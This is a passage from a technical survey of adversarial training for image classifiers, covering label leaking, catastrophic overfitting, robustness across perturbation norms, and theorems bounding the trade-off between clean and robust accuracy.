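*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had reported the same oddity on ImageNet and named it label leaking. Its FGSM-trained network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 87.0% of FGSM images at a budget of 16. FGSM computes its pattern from the correct label, and a single step produces a pattern simple enough for a network to recognise. If FGSM tended to brighten the same few pixels whenever the label was "ship", the network could output "ship" whenever those pixels were bright, whatever the rest of the picture showed. The effect disappeared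 when the attack did not use the correct label. It also disappeared when the attack took many steps, presumably because the patterns then varied more. Goodfellow's MNIST network from 2014 leaked labels too, but only 79 in 10,000 at ε = 0.3, too few for anyone to have noticed.

Label leaking inflates accuracy on the training attack, but it does not explain the collapse under multi-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues avoided leaking in their main experiment by training on a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely. At a budget of 16, this attack left an ordinary network with 29.5% accuracy and the adversarially trained network with 73.9%. The protection carried over to the other one-step attacks they tried. But when they repeated the attack in 20 small steps, accuracy was 0.7% for the ordinary network and 1.5% for the adversarially trained one.

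Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained the collapse. Training on FGSM examples minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\;x_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta),\;y)\big]$$

The examples depend on the weights θ, so training can lower this loss in two ways. It can remove the adversarial examples near each image, or it can change the loss around the image so that a single gradient no longer points to them. Suppose that raising one pixel by 8 would cause an error and lowering it would not. If the loss slopes the wrong way just around the original image, FGSM lowers the pixel and produces a harmless example. The training loss falls, but raising the pixel by 8 would still cause an error.

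To test this, Tramèr and colleagues examined Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet network. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a many-step attack could find on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the trained one. The trained network's gradients were longer on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), so they had not vanished as they had in defensive distillation, but they pointed in unhelpful directions. When the researchers moved each image by a random step of half the budget and then took one gradient step, the trained network's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random step raised it only to 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction.

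Examples computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other models. An undefended network misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of examples computed on an ordinary network of the same design. So the trained network withstood FGSM at least partly because the attack no longer produced strong examples from it.

On CIFAR-10, transferred examples exposed the fault, although the small random step did not, as the table shows. Mądry and colleagues computed FGSM examples on an ordinary network of the same size, which cut the FGSM-trained network's accuracy from 90.3% to 53.7%.

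Tramèr and colleagues proposed computing some of the adversarial training examples on other, fixed networks, so that the weights being trained cannot affect the strength of those examples. They called this ensemble adversarial training and tested it on ImageNet with black-box attacks transferred from networks not used in training. For their larger model, the highest error rate under any transferred attack was 44.4% with ordinary training, 34.5% with one-step adversarial training and 27.0% with the ensemble version. The method did little against an attacker who knows the weights, since white-box attacks with several steps or a random first step succeeded about as often as before.

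This model ranked first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on attacked images that the organisers had chosen to be easy. The final winner, a different defence, had the same average but scored only 11.8% under some attacks.

### Random starts and catastrophic overfitting

One gradient step can be enough for adversarial training if it starts from a random point within the perturbation budget. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8 with several versions of FGSM and tested them against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Starting each FGSM step from the original image gave 0.00% accuracy under PGD. Starting from a random point gave 44.01%, and lengthening the step from 8 to 10 raised this to 46.06%. With a step of 16, accuracy fell to 0.00%.

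They attributed this to the range of perturbations used in training. A step of 8 from the original image changes almost every pixel by exactly +8 or −8. A step of 16 from a random start between −8 and +8 always reaches or passes the edge of the budget, and the projection sets it back to the edge, so again only +8 and −8 occur. A step of 10 from a random start can take a pixel from −5 to +5, so training covers the interior of the budget as well as its edge.

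The same explanation fits an earlier failure. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on their own attack, which begins with a random step. The network reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but 18.0% against PGD. The random step changes every pixel by the same amount, either up or down. If the random step and the gradient step each change a pixel by half the budget, they either cancel out or add up to the full budget.

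Using the same network and the same techniques for speeding up training, Wong and colleagues reached 50.69% robust accuracy in 69 minutes with seven-step PGD training and 46.06% in 12 minutes with their best version of FGSM training. They called FGSM training as effective as PGD training, though these figures are slightly less favourable. Even so, a network trained on one-step examples kept most of its protection under a much stronger attack.

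When FGSM training fails, PGD accuracy drops to zero within a short stretch of training, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a CIFAR-10 run in which the drop came around the 13th pass through the data. At the same time, accuracy on FGSM examples jumped for both training and test images. Memorising the training images would not have raised accuracy on test images, so the network had overfitted to the attack.

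Because the drop is abrupt, a regular check with PGD on a few training images can catch it. Wong and colleagues stopped the run whose attack started from the original image when this check failed, and recovered a network with 38.86% accuracy under PGD. Its clean accuracy was 71.14%, compared with 85.18% for the full run.

The explanation based on the range of perturbations accounts for the experiments by Wong and colleagues, but researchers still disagree about the cause. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* also reports the drop with a one-step attack other than FGSM. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, call the cause unclear and propose an imbalance between the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the drop to a drift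 in the weights that does not affect the training loss.

### PGD training inside its own threat model

Training on PGD examples also protects against other attacks with the same budget. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy under PGD with 40 steps and one start, and 94.0% when they ran PGD on Carlini and Wagner's loss function instead. Accuracy was at least 95.4% on examples transferred from other networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss was 46.8%, one point higher than under standard 20-step PGD. The Carlini–Wagner tests mainly change the loss function, since they still search with PGD, but they support the conjecture that gradient attacks of this kind are about equally effective.

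Better evidence comes from small networks, for which a solver can compute robustness exactly. Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, one on PGD and one on FGSM with random starts. They then translated each network into linear constraints with yes-or-no variables, so that a solver could check whether any perturbation within a budget changes the network's answer for a given image. At ε = 0.1, no such perturbation existed for 96.7% of images with the PGD-trained network and 96.8% with the FGSM-trained one. Accuracy under PGD attack was 97.66% and 97.53%, so PGD missed successful perturbations for less than 1% of images. The solver's result covers every attack within the budget, including those that use no gradient. It is limited to small networks and small budgets because the solver could not finish in reasonable time at ε = 0.3 or on harder data sets.

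PGD training also needs a large enough network. Mądry and colleagues found that their smallest networks gave every image the same class after PGD training, although ordinary training on clean images would have made them accurate. The small version of their CIFAR-10 network had 43.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, about two points less than the version with layers ten times wider.

### Larger budgets

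The PGD-trained networks performed as well or better against attacks with smaller budgets than the one used in training, but the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply at budgets just above 0.3. Kurakin and colleagues had found that one-step training on ImageNet at a fixed budget made a network robust only at that budget, so they drew a different budget, from 0 to 16, for each training image. The results probably differ because PGD perturbations contain many intermediate values, while one-step perturbations lie at the edge of the budget.

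The inside of the MNIST network suggests why its protection ends so abruptly. Mądry and colleagues looked at the first layer and found that only 3 of its 32 filters did anything. Each of these had a single nonzero weight and acted as a threshold, with output

$$\max(0,\;\alpha x-\beta)$$

for a pixel value x. A pixel too dark to reach the threshold has no effect on the output, and neither does any change that leaves it below the threshold. MNIST suits this approach, since its digits are nearly pure black and white. According to Tramèr and colleagues, over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If a program rounds every pixel to black or white, a perturbation of up to 0.3 can change at most that 6%. They put such a rounding step in front of an ordinary network, with no adversarial training, and measured at most 11.4% error under an iterative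 attack at ε = 0.3, about the same as the adversarially trained network. A threshold works well until the budget is large enough to cross it, and then many pixels cross at once.

At ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so no defence can be expected to work. For smaller budgets that leave the image recognisable, training with a larger ε extends the protection, but the network is then less accurate against attacks within that larger budget. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues got 43.4% robust accuracy when they trained and tested at ε = 2/255, and 30.2% at ε = 4/255.

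### Other norms, rotations and shifts

Mądry and colleagues also attacked their ℓ∞-trained networks with ℓ2 perturbations. The MNIST network appeared to resist them very well, keeping fairly high accuracy up to an ℓ2 size of 4.5. A perturbation of that size can turn 20 black pixels white or raise 81 pixels by 0.5, and some of the altered digits could have confused a person.

That result did not hold up. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) used attacks with and without gradients and found the same network highly susceptible to ℓ2 changes and to changes of a few pixels (ℓ0). Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, confirmed that ℓ∞ training on MNIST masks the gradient for attacks in other norms. Because of the thresholds, a black pixel has a gradient of zero, so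 PGD cannot detect that raising it by 0.6 would change the answer. This does not matter under the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, which rules out such a change, but an ℓ2 budget allows it and a gradient attack misses it.

Schott and colleagues built a classifier that does not rely on adversarial training. It models each class of digit and assigns an image to the class whose model best reproduces it. They reported state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST under ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, and most of the adversarial examples they found looked partway between two digits. So resistance to several norms at once is possible on MNIST, at least against the attacks they devised.

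Rotations and shifts look small to a person but are large under any of these norms, because they change nearly every pixel along an edge. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the rotation and shift that worked best against each image. Tramèr and Boneh recount that training against ℓ∞ noise sometimes made networks more vulnerable to this attack than ordinary training did.

Combining a rotation with pixel changes is even more damaging. Tramèr and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 20 degrees and then applied an iterative ℓ∞ attack. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network stayed above 95% after the rotation alone but fell to 65% after both changes. Also flipping five random pixels per image brought it below 50%. The rounding network did equally badly.

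Robustness to one type of perturbation sometimes carries over to another. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with 32 attacks of five types. How much robustness carried over depended on the sizes of the perturbations as well as their types, so testing at a single size could mislead. Training against one type did not always improve robustness to another and sometimes reduced it.

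### Training on several attacks at once

If each kind of training covers one kind of change, an obvious remedy is to train on all of them. Combining separately trained networks does not work reliably, because an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, may be robust to neither. Tramèr and Boneh instead trained one network on several attacks A₁ to Aₙ. For each image they either used the attack that did most damage ("max") or averaged the loss over all of them ("avg"):

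$$L_{\max}=\max_i L\big(\theta,A_i(x),y\big)\qquad L_{\text{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_i L\big(\theta,A_i(x),y\big)$$

The "max" version matches an attacker who can pick the worst type of change for each image. Both versions run every attack on every image. Training also needed a faster ℓ1 attack, because the steepest step under ℓ1 changes only the most sensitive pixel. The faster attack changes all the pixels whose gradients rank above a chosen percentile, then projects the result back into the ℓ1 budget.

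Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks on two types of attack at once, either ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks or ℓ∞ attacks and rotations with shifts. The networks gained some resistance to both types, but their error was usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on the type being tested. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that such a trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical model.

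The network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks on MNIST did much worse. It seemed to withstand all three gradient attacks used in training, but attacks that use no gradient reduced its accuracy to 52%. It had learned real resistance to ℓ∞ changes but masked the gradient for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same fault in single-step training, where the weights also made the training attack weaker, but here the attacks took many steps. Athalye and colleagues had found no masking in PGD training on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, and this result shows that their finding does not extend to every data set and norm.

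An attacker may also mix types of change within one image, for instance by using half the perturbation budget for a rotation and half for noise. Tramèr and Boneh found that on CIFAR-10, networks were about as robust to mixtures of ℓp perturbations as to the worst single norm. But mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy further, so training on each type separately did not make the networks equally robust to the combination.

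Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that part of the poor result came from the training procedure. The "max" method compares the attacks only after each has finished, and it can leave a network strong under one norm and weak under another. At each iteration, their method instead takes one step for each norm from the current perturbation, projects each result into that norm's budget, and continues from the one with the highest loss. The search can therefore follow ℓ1 for a while and then switch to ℓ∞. They reported better worst-case accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against the worst of the three norms rose from 40.6% to 47.0%. Part of the apparent conflict between norms therefore came from a weak training attack, although the improvement does not show how much of the conflict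 remains.

Computing time is another obstacle, as running three attacks takes about three times as long as running one. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) picks one type of attack at random at each stage of training, on the conjecture that a network needs to be trained on every type at some point, but not on every type for each image.

### Attacks that nobody specified in advance

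Training on several attacks still requires a list of them. Four proposed methods are meant to work without a complete list, and each changes a different part of adversarial training.

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) changed the labels of training examples. As the perturbation grows, the target probabilities move from the correct class towards equal values for all classes. The network learns to become uncertain in the direction of an attack, and the uncertainty tends to persist beyond the training examples. At test time, the system rejects any input on which the network's confidence is below a threshold. Training on ℓ∞ examples alone gave protection against larger ℓ∞ perturbations and against ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 attacks. However, rejected images go unclassified, including a small share of clean ones. The defence is also harder to test, because an attack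 must aim for a wrong answer with high confidence, and one that only crosses the decision boundary will understate the danger.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced ℓp distances with a measure of how differently a neural network's internal units respond to two images, which agrees better with human judgements of similarity. The training attack may change an image in any way that keeps this distance small, so a single limit covers noise, colour shifts and slight distortions. They tested the trained model against five types of attack not used in training. Its accuracy against the worst of the five was more than double that of the next best model, though its clean accuracy fell somewhat. The protection still depends on the network that measures the distance, because a change that looks slight to a person but greatly changes that network's responses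 is outside the limit.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, kept the training attack and added a term to the loss. Let h(x) be the network's internal representation of an image, and S the perturbations used in training. The added term is proportional to

$$\max_{\delta_1,\delta_2\in S}\;\big\|h(x+\delta_1)-h(x+\delta_2)\big\|_2$$

which measures how far apart two perturbed versions of the same image can be in that representation. Ordinary adversarial training only asks that both versions get the right label. Keeping them close together as well improved accuracy under larger budgets and under other types of change, compared with adversarial training alone. Giving the term more weight lowered clean accuracy. The method relies on new attacks having effects on the representation that resemble those of the training attack, and an attack that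 moves it in an unrelated way would gain little resistance from the extra term.

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed to respond to new attacks instead of trying to predict them. They trained a network on one attack and, when another appeared, continued training on the new one. Continued training alone erodes the earlier protection, so they added a penalty on how far an attack moves the network's logits, a distance they had shown to bound the gap between the network's robustness to different attacks. In experiments on three image data sets and more than 100 combinations of attacks, the penalty improved robust accuracy with little extra training time. However, the defender must know the new attack before training on it, and until then the network has only whatever protection carries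 over from earlier training.

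## What proofs say about the limits of adversarial training

Networks trained against one attack often fail against others, and networks trained against several attacks usually resist each one a little less well than networks trained against that attack alone. Experiments alone cannot show whether a better training method would remove these losses, and proofs can show it only for data simple enough to analyse. The main theorems hold for any classifier, however it was trained, so they cover distilled networks too. But the theorems set upper limits on robustness, and defensive distillation gave so little robustness that in practice these limits matter only for adversarial training.

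### A linear classifier under two attacks

Take a linear classifier with 100 features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. The amount by which an attacker can lower the score of a "yes" example depends on the norm:

$$\ell_\infty:\;\; \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| \qquad\qquad \ell_1:\;\; \varepsilon\,\max_i |w_i|$$

An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to ε, so every weight contributes to the loss. An ℓ1 attacker has a limit on the total change across all features, and does the most damage by applying all of it to the feature with the largest weight.

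| Weights | Loss under ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | Loss under ℓ1, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1, the rest 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A hundred weights of 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If both classifiers give an example a score of 0.5, the ℓ∞ attack changes the answer of only the classifier with a hundred small weights, and the ℓ1 attack changes the answer of only the classifier with one large weight. An ℓ2 attack lowers the score by ε times the length of the weight vector, which is 1 in both cases, so both scores fall by the same amount.

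Adversarial training builds the loss from the attack into the training objective. With the hinge loss, a common choice for linear classifiers that penalises any correct-class score below 1, training against an ℓ∞ attack minimises the average of

$$\max\Big(0,\;\,1-y\,w^{\top}x+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)$$

where the label y is +1 or −1. Each unit of weight on a feature raises the average score by that feature's correlation with the label, and costs ε. A feature is therefore worth using, roughly speaking, only if its correlation is greater than ε. Training against ℓ∞ attacks concentrates the weight on a few strong features, which is what an ℓ1 attacker exploits. Training against ℓ1 attacks penalises only the largest weight and so favours spreading the weight over many features, which helps an ℓ∞ attacker.

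Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, observed this threshold on MNIST with linear classifiers trained to tell fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training put weight on only a few strongly correlated pixels. They then trained a classifier without adversarial training, using only the most strongly correlated pixels, and it was also robust. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

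### One reliable feature and many weak ones

To find out whether any classifier could avoid this exchange, Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial classification task:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The feature x₁ is reliable because it equals y with a high probability p. The other d features are weak, and each varies randomly with a mean of ηy, where η is small, and a standard deviation of 1.

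Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that averages only the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the reliable feature.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Subtracting 0.06 from each weak feature of a positive example moves their average from about +0.03 to about −0.03, the average for a negative example. The averaging classifier then gets 99.9% of examples wrong. The reliable feature still matches the label 95% of the time, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

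The theorem says that no cleverer classifier escapes. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this task, then against ℓ∞ attacks with ε ≥ 2η,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When p = 0.95, the fraction equals 19, so each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the maximum possible robust accuracy by 19 points.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
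|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The proof works because attacked examples look exactly like certain unmodified ones. On 5% of unmodified examples, the reliable feature is wrong while the weak features still lean towards the correct label. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes errors on at most 1% of all examples, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these conflicts. The attack creates the same kind of conflict in 95% of examples, but with the reliable feature right and the weak ones wrong. Because the features have the same distribution in both cases, the classifier still follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of all examples.

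For other values of p, let A be how often the classifier contradicts both kinds of feature when they agree, and B how often it follows the reliable feature when they disagree. Then

$$\text{clean error}=pA+(1-p)B,\qquad \text{accuracy under this attack}=(1-p)A+pB$$

Because p is at least ½, the accuracy under attack cannot exceed p/(1−p) times the clean error, which is the theorem.

The bound does not depend on the size of the network or the amount of data. It applies even to a classifier with perfect knowledge of the distribution, and the classifier with the highest clean accuracy is necessarily fragile. Adversarial training still improves robustness on this task. Tsipras and colleagues analyzed a soft-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, with p at most 0.975 and η at least 4/√d. They proved that ordinary training gives it over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust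 accuracy, while adversarial training makes it ignore the weak features, so that both accuracies become p. With p = 0.95, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a little over 4 points and raises robust accuracy by at least 94 points.

### Two attacks that no classifier can resist together

Tramèr and Boneh took over the same distribution and asked about two kinds of attack instead of clean accuracy. Let R(f; S) be the error rate of a classifier f when an attacker picks the worst perturbation from a set S. Let S∞ contain all ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to 2η, and S₁ all ℓ1 perturbations of size up to 2. Their theorem states that for every classifier f,

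$$\tfrac12\Big[R(f;S_\infty)+R(f;S_1)\Big]\;\ge\;\tfrac12$$

A classifier that always answers +1 has an error rate of ½ against both attacks, so no classifier can do better on average.

In their proof, the ℓ∞ attack can make the weak features of a positive example look negative without changing its reliable feature. The ℓ1 attack can flip the reliable feature of a negative example, which takes an ℓ1 change of exactly 2, and leave its weak features negative. Both altered examples then come from the same distribution, with a reliable feature that is usually +1 and weak features that lean towards −1. They have opposite labels, so any answer a classifier gives is right for one and wrong for the other, and its accuracies under the two attacks add up to 1.

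Each attack is harmless to some classifier. With the earlier illustrative numbers, a classifier that uses only the reliable feature keeps 95% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. For a positive example, the sum of the 10,000 weak features averages about 300, with a standard deviation of 100. An ℓ1 attack can lower that sum by only 2, so the averaging classifier stays at 99.9%. The result extends to other pairs of dual norms like ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but not to ℓ2, which is its own dual. This matches the linear example, where an ℓ2 attack affected both classifiers equally.

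Tramèr and Boneh also proved a version for rotations and shifts. They arranged the features in a grid, added some noise to the reliable feature, and let the attacker move it to any of N positions. A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring every position where the reliable feature might be, but that leaves only the weak features, which a small ℓ∞ attack can reverse. The average error against the two attacks is at least ½ minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For shifts of up to three pixels, which give N = 49, they estimated numerically that every classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%, although a classifier that had to resist only one of the attacks could keep its error against that attack below 10%. This fits the earlier finding that training against ℓ∞ noise sometimes made image networks more vulnerable to rotations.

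They also analysed attackers who mix two kinds of change in one input. For a linear classifier, spending half the budget on each of two ℓp attacks causes a loss equal to the average of the two attacks' losses, which cannot exceed the larger. The classifier with a hundred weights of 0.1, for example, loses 0.55 to an even mixture of the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks but 1.0 to the ℓ∞ attack alone. Combining a shift with ℓ∞ noise, however, can do more harm than either change alone, because the shift can move the reliable feature to a position with a lower weight before the noise is added. Their CIFAR-10 networks followed the same pattern.

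These theorems prove that such conflicts are possible, but they don't show that photographs contain them. Tramèr and Boneh pointed out that distributions of this kind are much simpler than real data and are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suspected instead that current networks learn superficial statistics that resemble the weak features.

### How far robustness can carry over

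Other theorems put a ceiling on how much worse a network can do under a new attack than under the one it trained on. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, considered a training attack S and a stronger attack T that allows everything S allows and more. The penalty that they added to adversarial training measures how far apart an attack can drive the internal representations h of two altered versions of the same input. Their theorem uses the average of that greatest distance over inputs under T, which they called the variation V(h,T). If L(T) and L(S) are the average losses under the two attacks, then

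$$L(T)-L(S)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

Here σ limits how much the last part of the network can stretch distances between representations, and ρ limits how fast the loss changes with the network's output. The worst input under S is also available to an attacker using T, so the representations of the two worst inputs are at most V apart on average. Their losses therefore differ by at most σρV on average.

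A defender who does not know T cannot measure V(h,T), so Dai and colleagues asked when the variation under S limits the variation under T. It does in the example with 100 features, where an ℓ1 attack of size 1 can move the score at most ten times as far as an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1, whatever the weights. They proved that a similar fixed factor exists for any linear representation that does not stretch some directions far more than others. They also showed that no such factor exists when the training "attack" changes nothing, as in ordinary training. The variation under S is then zero for every network, so it puts no limit on the variation under T.

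No one knows whether neural networks have such a factor. Dai and colleagues measured 315 saved CIFAR-10 networks for each of two training attacks, and in every comparison a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. That is encouraging, but the theorem requires the factor to hold for every network that training could produce. Dai and colleagues also warned that the bounds can be quite loose and may predict losses under new attacks poorly.

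A more recent bound removes the requirement that the new attack contain the old one, which ruled out comparing, say, ℓ2 noise with a colour shift. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured how far each attack can move the logits from their values on the unmodified input. Let D₁(x) and D₂(x) be the greatest such distances for an input x under two attacks, and L₁ and L₂ the average losses under them. For a sample of n inputs, they proved that with probability at least 1 − q,

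$$L_1-L_2\;\le\;\frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[D_1(x_i)+D_2(x_i)\big]+M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/q)}{2n}}$$

where M₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the logits, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. The last term allows for chance in the sample. For a loss between 0 and 1, 10,000 inputs and q = 0.05, it is about 0.014. The same sum also bounds the gap between the clean loss and the loss when an attacker may choose either attack.

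Two common loss measures do not satisfy the assumptions. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has no upper limit, as Dai and colleagues noted. The error rate has a limit, but it can jump from 0 to 1 when the logits move slightly across a decision boundary, so no finite M₁ covers it in general. The bound does hold for capped cross-entropy. It is a useful guide to accuracy but does not guarantee it. A network trained on ℓ2 attacks with a penalty on logit movement had 48.2% accuracy under a spatial attack it had not trained on, compared with 2.1% without the penalty.

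These bounds allow robustness to carry over from one attack to another without contradicting the theorem of Tramèr and Boneh, because they limit only the difference between the losses under the two attacks. A classifier that gives every input the same answer has no variation and the same error under every attack, and that error equals the best average the theorem allows. Making the outputs less sensitive reduces the difference between the losses, but it can do so by raising the lower loss as well as by lowering the higher one. In one of the 2022 experiments, penalising variation raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy against the worst of several attacks from 1.1% to 14.7% but cut its clean accuracy from 85.9% to 72.7%.

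### When the obstacle is a shortage of data

More data does not help in the task Tsipras and colleagues studied, because no classifier for it is both very accurate and robust. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a different task, where such a classifier exists but takes many more examples to learn than one that is only accurate.

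Their inputs have d features, and the two classes form round clouds of points centred on the vectors θ and −θ. A typical feature of θ is about 1 in size, so θ has a length of about √d, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of up to a constant times d^(1/4). For large d, the noise in any one feature can be much larger than the signal, but combining all the features makes the signal clear enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error from a single labelled example.

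For robust classification under ℓ∞ attacks, with ε up to ¼ but not very small, they proved two results (c and c′ are constants):

- With at least c ε²√d examples, a simple average of the examples gives a linear classifier with at most 1% robust error.
- With fewer than about c′ ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost ½, whatever model it uses and however long it computes.

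The two limits agree except for the logarithm. If the number of features grows a hundredfold, robust learning needs roughly ten times as many examples, while ordinary learning still needs only one example.

The lower limit comes from how well θ can be estimated from n examples. Call the best estimate z. With few examples, each coordinate of z is small, because the data contain little information about any single feature. If none exceeds ε, an attacker with the same data can subtract z from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Given the training examples, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, and no algorithm can tell them apart. The classifier got its clean accuracy by adding up many weak signals, and the attack cancels each one. Since the perturbation depends on the training data and not on the classifier, it works against every model trained on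 those examples.

Schmidt and colleagues found that the form of the data matters as much as its amount. In their second task, every feature is either +1 or −1 and is only weakly correlated with the label. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer value undoes any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is then enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images a network needed to become robust. On CIFAR-10, such a layer made no significant difference. This helps explain why robust MNIST networks learned thresholds on their own, and why results on MNIST are a poor guide to colour photographs.

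Some of the additional examples can be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved that the expected robust error splits into a part for ordinary accuracy and a part for how stable the predictions are under attack. Stability can be checked without labels by comparing a network's outputs for two versions of an input. They argued that, with enough unlabelled data, learning robustly can be almost as easy as ordinary learning.

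However, more data does not help with every task. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), Chen and colleagues proved that a larger training set can widen the performance gap between a robust model and an ordinary one. The effect again depends on the data distribution. If the robust classifier must ignore useful but fragile features, extra data helps the ordinary classifier use those features but does not improve the robust one.

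### Image classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that classifiers of real images need not trade accuracy for robustness. Their argument starts with a classifier that chooses the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. If any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, an unmodified input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other, so the classifier labels it correctly. If an attacker moves the input by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays correct.

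They then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes in four data sets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The argument holds only if these distances are at least twice the budget.

| Data set | Usual budget ε | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, two training images | Smallest distance, test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
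| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

To get these figures, Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. The MNIST distances are large enough even for the budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used. Yang and colleagues also built proof-of-concept neural networks with high clean and robust accuracy on some of these data sets, to show that networks can represent such classifiers. They concluded that the trade-off seen in practice comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the images.

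They replied to Tsipras and colleagues that the artificial task lacks this separation. Its reliable feature is sometimes wrong, and its weak features follow normal distributions, which have no outer limit, so positive and negative examples can lie arbitrarily close together. They also objected that the theorem requires ε ≥ 2η, a budget large enough to reverse the weak features, whereas the budgets in image experiments are much smaller than the distance between classes.

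### Which assumptions carry the dispute

In this model, robustness lowers clean accuracy by the amount that fragile features add to what robust ones provide, so the size of the trade-off depends on p, the reliability of the strong feature. If p were 1, that feature alone would give perfect clean and robust accuracy, and there would be no trade-off. If p were 0.99, a classifier could reach 99% on both, and fragile features could add at most one percentage point of clean accuracy.

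The theorem also depends on a budget large enough to override the weak features, as Yang and colleagues argued. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, the averaging classifier fails completely at ε = 0.06. At ε = 0.01, it keeps 97.7% accuracy under attack and 99.9% without one, both higher than the reliable feature's accuracy.

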